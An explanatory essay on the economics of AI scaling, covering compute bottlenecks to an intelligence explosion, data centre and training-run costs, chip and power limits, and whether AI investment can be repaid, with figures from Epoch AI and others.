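AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates whether extra researchers can make up for limited compute, using records of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift between researchers and compute when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two can largely replace each other, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole effort. The table shows what 100 times as many researchers would achieve with no extra compute, in a simple case where both inputs have equal weight.

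| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu got both extremes from the same data. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted research compute in FLOP, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Frontier models have grown so fast that each full-size experiment has become more expensive even though FLOP have become cheaper.

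Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The two researchers had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

Whether learning methods are the real limit depends largely on whether small experiments can identify better ones. Sutskever pointed out that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, equivalent to about two of today's. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Patel, because an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

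*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson and Eth, 2025) concludes that the whole feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The usual test is how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is more than one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that accounting for limited compute cuts the number by about two thirds, to below one.

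Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also conclude that AI progress does not yet appear to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The team calls this a rough estimate and says the figure has been rising, so the acceleration could become self-sustaining soon.

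### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers might not be a million times as useful as one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard forecasts ignore this by assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit.

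Some work has to happen in order. If a project includes ten week-long training runs, and each depends on the result of the one before, the project will take at least ten weeks however many researchers join. Faster chips would shorten the runs, but more chips would only allow more projects at the same time.

Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. AI systems can do this more easily because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

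How much this matters depends on how quickly people and AI systems get better at dividing up research. If those improvements keep pace with growth in the number of researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they are slower than that growth but faster than overall technological progress, an explosion takes longer. If they are slower than both, automation might raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

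Nobody has measured well how much more a larger group of agents can achieve in the same time. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which shows that very large teams can succeed when software can check each step of a proof, but not how much 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same time. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed period to make a small language model cheaper to train.

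### What a more efficient learner would still need

If a new method made each token as useful as ten are today, the loss due to limited data would fall from 0.031 to 0.013 for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, according to the scaling law from the first section. The loss due to limited parameters would stay at 0.044. Using extra compute to enlarge the model would then lower the loss about three times as much as using it to process more text. Data would no longer be the bottleneck, and the developer would need more chips to make further progress.

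The new method might also use more compute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a system that learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses those predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, its typical score across a set of Atari games was above the human benchmark, but it used a lot of compute for each move. Some methods save both data and compute. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on computer-generated grid patterns before training it on text, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The post predicts that such easy gains will run out, leaving methods that use extra compute to save data.

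For most jobs, the remaining obstacle would be access to workplaces. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings, within four months a model would have 300 years of experience to learn from. But many companies would refuse to share these recordings (see the previous section).

Forethought thinks a high enough price could persuade companies to sell their data, but gives an example of how that could fail. Three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell to an AI developer, their industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, total profits are $5, and the company that holds out can claim $4 because the developer still needs its data. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others sell first.

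A developer could instead offer each company its own model that no competitor can use. Forethought expects such deals and thinks AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. But learning would be slower than with pooled data, and the developer could no longer spread the cost of teaching a skill over every customer. Where only one person knows how to do a job, the model would have to learn by watching that person work.

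## What a very large AI supercomputer costs and what limits its size

If better learning methods eased the shortage of data, developers would need more chips to make further progress. The largest training runs already use AI supercomputers, which are data centres full of AI chips that can work together on one job. Analysts compare these sites by IT power, the power their computers draw at full load. The biggest have reached about one gigawatt, more than San Diego uses on average, and cost tens of billions of dollars each.

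### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI has modelled a typical one-gigawatt data centre owned and run by a large American cloud company. It takes all its power from the grid and uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers, each a rack of 72 chips. Building it costs $38 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, $26 billion of that is for servers and networking, and $12 billion is for the building, land and power connection. Epoch AI's Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier found in May 2026 that running the site costs another $0.9 billion a year and that servers account for 60% of the total cost.

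The table combines these figures. The 60% share implies the split between servers and networking.

| Item | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $21 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Networking | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Building, land and power connection | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | – | $0.3 billion |

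The yearly items add up to slightly more than Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion, partly because of rounding. Land also has a lower yearly charge than a building because it doesn't wear out.

Chips make up most of the server cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, needed just over 200 megawatts for 100,000 GB200 chips. At that rate, a gigawatt can power about half a million chips. Each does the work of 2.5 H100s and, according to Epoch AI's price data, costs about $37,000, so the chips account for about $18 billion of the $21 billion server cost.

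Electricity is a much smaller item. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1 million kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year

If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost of the site would rise by only about 7%.

### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

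The yearly figures for servers and buildings come from a capital recovery factor. This is the share of the purchase price that an owner must earn each year to recover the money, with interest, before the asset wears out:

factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. A rate of 9% gives these values if servers last about 5.5 years and buildings about 14. Each dollar spent on servers then costs 24 cents a year, roughly 18 cents to replace the equipment and 6 cents in interest.

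Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion a year depends heavily on how long the IT equipment stays useful. The total rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Old AI chips could lose their value quickly or hold it. The performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so the same money should buy more than three times as much performance in three years. An owner of old chips would then struggle to compete on price. But old chips keep their value while new ones are scarce. Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in 2024, and Anthropic was using it in 2026, according to Epoch AI's records of large sites.

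### Why other estimates are higher

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. With the same recovery factors and electricity bill, that gives

$30 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 + $0.6 billion ≈ $9.6 billion a year

The units probably explain most of the gap. The earlier figure is per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out network switches and other equipment between the servers. The newer one is per gigawatt of IT power, which includes them and which Epoch AI puts at 1.14 times server power. Dividing the earlier $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, split into $26.3 billion and $12.3 billion, which almost exactly matches the newer estimate. Both versions come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes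 cooling, so the cost of a data centre seems to have hardly changed.

The next generation may cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion. That includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion. Foxconn also expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the investment firm Bernstein reaches the same amount by assuming a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the site would have to run at full load all year to use $1.3 billion of electricity. Applying Epoch AI's recovery factors to Foxconn's figures gives a cost of about $11 billion a year.

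Companies that design their own chips pay less. Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times as much performance per dollar as the GB200 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google buys at close to manufacturing cost, without Nvidia's profit margin. Location has less effect on cost, since chip prices are about the same everywhere. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds similar total costs for a 100-megawatt site in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates.

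### The cost of one training run

Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. Suppose its owner used the whole site for one training run lasting 100 days, and the chips achieved 35% of their rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This would be nine times the largest known run, and would need about 120 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter. The cost is the site's share of a gigawatt, times the yearly cost, times the share of a year:

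0.946 × $8.5 billion × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.2 billion

Electricity accounts for only about $150 million of the run's $2.2 billion cost. Most of the rest covers the wear, ageing and financing of equipment that cost about $36 billion to install, so a developer can't make such a run unless someone has first spent many times its cost on equipment.

The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions, changing one at a time.

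| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | $2.2 billion |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 9 × 10²⁷ | $2.2 billion |
| IT equipment lasts three years | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | $3.4 billion |
| IT equipment lasts seven years | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | $1.8 billion |
| Developer rents the chips | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | About $6 billion |

The 8-bit row may be the most realistic, since Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's rated speed. The last row uses Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. An owner that could rent out its chips at that price gives up about $6 billion by training on them, even though its own costs are much lower.

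### Experiments, failed runs and salaries

The $2.2 billion covers only the final run. Before it, developers test ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong and train models they never release. Epoch AI finds that final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same holds here, the developer would spend at least $8.8 billion on research and development compute, more than the cost of running Colossus 2 for a year.

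Salaries add to the cost of compute. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47–67% of the total, research staff for 29–49% (including shares in the company) and energy for 2–6%. At those proportions, a model that used $8.8 billion of compute would cost between $12 billion and $17 billion in total. That is probably too high, because a company that uses ten times as much compute doesn't need ten times as many researchers.

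Published training costs for the same model can therefore differ several-fold. A low figure usually covers only the final training run, priced at what the computing costs the hardware's owner. A high one may use rental prices and include experiments and staff.

### How training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models that were among the ten largest of their time. They multiplied the chip-hours each run used by the value the chips lost per hour, then added networking and energy. The cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at almost the same rate but were about twice as high.

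Cottier's team projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At the growth rate they found, the first $100 million runs would have come in about 2024, or 2023 at rental prices. Costs have since grown faster, and Epoch AI now estimates that they multiply by 3.5 each year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million in mid-2024 would reach about $2 billion by the end of 2026, close to the figure for the Colossus 2 example.

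After another three years at this rate, a single run would cost $94 billion. At today's prices, that would pay for 11 gigawatts of IT power for a year.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. In a 2024 study of the limits on training, Epoch AI found that packaging and memory were limiting the supply of chips. Memory makers had already sold almost all their output until 2026. Processors were easier to get, since the two million H100 chips expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors.

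Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each new chip to rise by 44% a year, which implies that the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

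Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the supply of new chips. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and using a larger share of the chips for each run. If runs stopped getting longer, the largest run's share would have to double every year to sustain this growth.

The largest training runs can still grow faster than the supply of chips by using a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and the world's total had tripled that year. If the total grew another 2.5 times in 2026, it is now around 40 million, and Colossus 2 has about 4% of it. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied developer could put about 26% of the world's AI chips into one run. If the share doubled every year, it would go from 4% to 26% in a little under three years. After that,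 the largest runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

Developers in China face a tighter limit. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Power and the grid

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and expected power to be the first limit that developers met. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts including cooling. The projected run was about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise by a factor of

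5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

or to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought that single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by then, and that a developer could combine several sites to reach somewhere between 2 and 45 gigawatts.

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In November 2026, the largest site was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at an estimated 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate Abilene at 824 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The order of the first two is uncertain because one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be the largest in 2028, at 2,263 megawatts.

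A supercomputer with more power doesn't always have more computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. New Carlisle should have about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt when finished, whereas Colossus 2 already has 1.6 million. These more efficient chips are why the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than the record for power.

The main difficulty in powering a very large AI supercomputer is connecting it to the grid, since the world can generate enough electricity. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, compared with total US generating capacity of around 1,200. That is about half of France's capacity and 90% of the United Kingdom's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But in the United States, new power plants have recently waited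 an average of five years to connect to the grid, and a transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power. Those behind the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run power supplies separate from the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant in 2024 at about $0.9 billion per gigawatt without carbon capture, a small addition to a $38 billion site. Turbines now seem to cost more. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, doubling turbine prices lowers the value of a 100-megawatt data centre by $168 million, or about $1.7 billion per gigawatt.

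Paying extra for power makes sense because waiting costs more. In the same model, a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by $543 million, while doubling the price of grid electricity for its whole life reduces it by $441 million. The loss from a delay is mainly income the owner would have earned by renting out or using the chips, so a delay would cost less if today's high rental prices fell.

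Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that power would constrain growth but not stop it. American data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI estimated could reach 90 by 2030. Other uses would take about 60, leaving 30 gigawatts for AI. If the best-supplied developer had 26% of that, the same share as for chips, it could put about 8 gigawatts into one run, a little more than the 6 that the projected run would need. Epoch AI also warned that new electrical transformers could take up to two years to arrive. The forecast for AI now looks cautious, because AI chips in the United States may already need about 20 gigawatts. That figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up there.

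### Two years of construction

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In November 2025, its estimates for individual sites ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. It dates the start of work from satellite images of land clearing, and the finish from permits, company statements and visible cooling equipment.

Construction time makes it risky to follow the trend in training compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases nearly 30-fold in 2.1 years. A company that wants to do the largest training run when its site opens must therefore commit to a site far larger than it currently needs, before it knows how good the next models will be or how much they will earn.

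It also means that we can already identify the sites of 2028. Epoch AI expects a Google site called Goodnight to have 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million by January 2028. These dates can slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

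### Moving data between chips

A developer can't speed up a training run indefinitely by adding chips, because the chips have to exchange results. Each chip can process different text, handle different layers of the model, or do part of the work within a layer. Developers usually combine these methods. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, split the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the work within layers 8 ways, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

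When the work is split among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² transfers to or from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the transfers only to a quarter. When the pieces become small enough, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

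Epoch AI calculated in a 2024 analysis of data movement that a three-month training run would become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is only 40 times the largest known run and about four times the Colossus 2 example. Developers could go further, but they would waste a growing share of their chips' capacity.

Processing more text between updates to the model would raise the threshold, since each chip would have more to do before exchanging results. If the amount of text can grow with the dataset as fast as one experiment suggested, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But beyond a certain point, larger batches improve the model less per token. The threshold is probably also higher for current equipment, because the analysis used chips that communicate quickly only in groups of eight, while GB200 racks link 72.

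When a training run is spread over several data centres, the sites must also exchange changes to the model after each update. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that, for a model with 16 trillion parameters and one high-end network switch at each site, this exchange would take about five seconds and limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Sites can use many switches at once, and with the connections Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit would be between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips. Distance is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from combining sites if none of them has enough power alone.

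### The latency wall

Latency, the minimum delay before one chip can use another's result, sets a harder limit. Extra chips can't overcome it, because each update to the model has to wait for the one before.

Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, in batches of B tokens. It needs 20N/B updates. For each update, data passes forward and backward through every layer, with two exchanges between chips each way. An update therefore takes at least 4 × layers × delay, and a run that lasts a time t can train a model no larger than

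N = t × B ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

Epoch AI assumed 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run. Under these assumptions, each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and the largest possible model would have about 400 trillion parameters and take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

That is 40,000 times the largest known run, so the wall is well over six years away even at the current growth rate. The wall may matter eventually because latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance. A developer could move the wall by using larger batches or a model with fewer layers, but few published experiments show how far either approach would work.

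### When longer runs stop paying

A developer with a fixed number of chips can use more compute by training for longer. Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which partly explains why compute has grown faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that extending a run stops being worthwhile at about nine months.

The reason is that chips and methods improve while a run is under way. Suppose a developer must finish by a certain date and is choosing when to start. An earlier start gives more days of computing, but locks in older chips and methods. If a year's progress in methods makes compute go three times as far, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as many FLOP each year, waiting a year makes each dollar 4.05 times as effective. The value of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

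T × 4.05^(−T)

which is highest when T is 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. This gives Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. The uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months, and at the current trend frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027.

The most useful length for a training run gets shorter as progress speeds up. Epoch AI's newer estimate, given in the previous section, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which would put the limit at under five months. Runs may then already be close to that limit, and further growth in compute would have to come from more or faster chips. Without longer runs, compute growth would slow from five times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips more quickly.

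### The 2030 projection compared with what exists

Epoch AI's projection of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. xAI's Grok 4, released a year later, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was ahead of that path. Epoch AI has recorded no larger run since. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in a little over 100 days. The hardware has therefore kept pace, but nobody has disclosed a run of that size.

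The table shows when the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at different growth rates, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Growth in the largest run | What it assumes | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | The trend since 2020 continues | Spring 2029 |
| 3.6 times a year | Runs stop getting longer | Spring 2030 |
| 2.5 times a year | Runs grow only as fast as the supply of new chips | Early 2032 |

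A check based on actual construction gives a similar answer. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 12 million H100-equivalents, eight times the size of Colossus 2, if it lasted nine months and used 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. If the record rises from 1.5 million at Colossus 2 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, its doubling time would be a little under 11 months, slower than in the past two years. At that pace, a site with 12 million would open in the second half of 2029, and the run would finish around the middle of 2030. The projection looks achievable, but a one-year delay would push the run's completion past the end of the decade.

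Twelve million H100-equivalents would need about 5.4 gigawatts at Hyperion's planned efficiency, more than twice the power of the largest site now under construction. The developer would have to combine several sites or wait for more efficient chips. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the equipment and buildings would cost about $205 billion, and using them for nine months would cost about $34 billion.

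## Whether the spending can be repaid out of the work AI does

A gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, as much as 85,000 workers paid $100,000 each. About 160 million people work in the United States, so even the largest AI supercomputer is cheap compared with what employers pay for labour. Several researchers used comparisons like this to predict that companies would spend far more on AI than they did at the time. Companies now spend close to $1 trillion a year on it, and it is much less clear that they will earn that money back.

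### Early versions of the argument

In 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies could already afford far more powerful systems but had not noticed. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. The projects took longer than that. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, first passed 100 times GPT-3's training compute in 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B.

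In a 2020 framework for forecasting transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra assumed, judging by past megaprojects, that a developer might spend up to 1% of the largest country's GDP on one training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* converts this to $233 billion, based on American GDP in 2021. The 2030 training run in the previous section would cost about $34 billion, a seventh of that limit. Cotra also suggested a more direct method, estimating the value a transformative model would create and how much of it the developer could keep.

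The researcher Carl Shulman similarly argued in interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that investment could keep growing as long as each generation of models earned enough to justify the next. His reason was that the world pays tens of trillions of dollars a year for human labour.

### A test for repayment

The argument becomes a test if the yearly cost of the equipment is set against the income it could bring in:

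annualised cost ≤ W × a × k

W is the wage bill for the work in question, a is the share of that work AI does, and k is the share of the value that AI companies keep. "AI companies" here means everyone who has to be repaid from AI revenue, including the owners of the data centres.

Suppose two million people in an occupation earn $100,000 each, and AI does 10% of their work. The wage bill is $200 billion, so AI's share of the work is worth $20 billion. If AI companies keep a quarter of that, they receive $5 billion a year, which is too little to pay for a one-gigawatt site. If they keep half, they receive $10 billion, which is enough.

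The table gives the number of workers whose pay would cover investments of different sizes. The last row uses the estimate in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032 at $41 billion per gigawatt. With the recovery factors from the previous section, each gigawatt would cost about $9 billion a year.

| Investment | Cost per year | Workers at $100,000, if AI companies keep all the value | Workers, if they keep a quarter |
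|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion cluster | $0.22 billion | 2,200 | 9,000 |
| A one-gigawatt site | $8.5 billion | 85,000 | 340,000 |
| One year of AI investment at $1 trillion | $220 billion | 2.2 million | 9 million |
| 183 gigawatts in the United States | $1.6 trillion | 16 million | 64 million |

American employers pay about $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits, and the world's workers earn about $50 trillion. To repay one year of investment at the current rate, AI companies would need income equal to 1.4% of American pay, or 0.4% of world pay. For five such years, they would need about 7% of American pay, or just over 2% of world pay. For the full 183 gigawatts, they would need 10% of American pay, or 3% of world pay. If they keep only a quarter of the value of the work AI does, repaying the investment in the full 183 gigawatts would require AI to do work worth 40% of American pay,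 or 13% of world pay.

The comparison with wages is therefore very favourable for a single cluster but much less so for the whole industry. It is also based on today's pay. If AI took over a large part of an occupation, pay for that work would probably fall, and so would the price that AI companies could charge. But employers would buy more of the work once it was cheaper.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

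Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the argument into a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for more chips and for research that makes each chip do more. Some of the computing trains AI systems, and larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs "digital workers", which produce output alongside people, machines and land. Part of that output is then reinvested in chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time.

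In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025 under the default settings. That is about a quarter of world output and half of what the world's workers earn. The planner invests so much because full automation would be worth a large part of the world's wage bill every year, so bringing it forward by even one year could justify spending trillions of dollars.

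Potlogea and Ho then tried more cautious assumptions. Initial investment barely changed when they assumed that companies capture only a fraction of the benefits of their research, but it fell from 24% of world output to about 15% when they added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. Actual investment is about 1% of world output.

Epoch AI itself describes some of the model's predictions as unrealistic. For example, the default settings predict that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho think is extremely unlikely. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also acknowledges that the model doesn't account for a possible shortage of data, which could make its automation dates too early.

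GATE has no competing companies or market prices, which is its most important omission for the question of repayment. Its planner counts every benefit to anyone, which amounts to setting k in the test to 1. GATE therefore supports the claim that the world would gain from more investment in AI, but it can't show whether investors would get their money back.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work in the opposite direction, starting from what companies actually spend. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so a surge in investment shows how much productivity companies expect. They find that planned spending for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises 2.7-fold. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to total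 GDP growth by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could add as much as 58 points.

This is a useful measure of what companies must believe, but it is not evidence that they are right. A company that invests because it fears falling behind a rival would look the same in the data as one that expects large profits.

### Who keeps the value, and for how long

An AI company can charge nearly as much as a worker's wage only if no competitor offers a similar model for less. Otherwise, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and customers keep the savings. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so these reductions have so far lowered its growth by about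 a tenth.

Models also lose their lead quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a competitor could match a $2.2 billion training run for about $220 million a year later. The original developer would therefore have about a year to recover its costs before facing much cheaper competition. In the previous section's example, those costs include at least $8.8 billion of research and development compute, equal to the pay of 88,000 workers. The developer would then have to recover the costs of a larger, more expensive model just as quickly. If the compute needed only halves each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the competitor would still need $1.1 billion after a year, and the first model would keep its value for longer.

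The chips last longer, but nobody knows how much longer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google telling investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Google invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including roughly $33 billion in this equipment. Spread over six years, that $33 billion is a cost of $5.5 billion a year. If the equipment is worth replacing after three years, the true cost is $11 billion a year and Google's reported profits are too high.

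Better software can make old chips more valuable. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that better hardware helps only newly installed chips, whereas better software helps all of them. For instance, Meta expects its AI agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But competitors' chips benefit from better software too, so customers are likely to get much of the gain through lower prices.

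Late income also makes the spending harder to repay, because servers age whether or not they earn anything. Suppose a server lasts five and a half years and its owner needs a 9% return. If income starts a year late, the server must earn 28% more in each remaining year to make up for the delay, and if income starts two years late, 72% more.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The table shows its results for the second and third quarters of that year, as Nolan reports them.

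| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, enough to pay 680,000 workers $100,000 each. Customers' spending on AI is already significant compared with wages.

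Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. The company mainly blames the operating loss on compute it bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. It also cites a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The adjusted margin in the table leaves out that charge and payments to staff in shares. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

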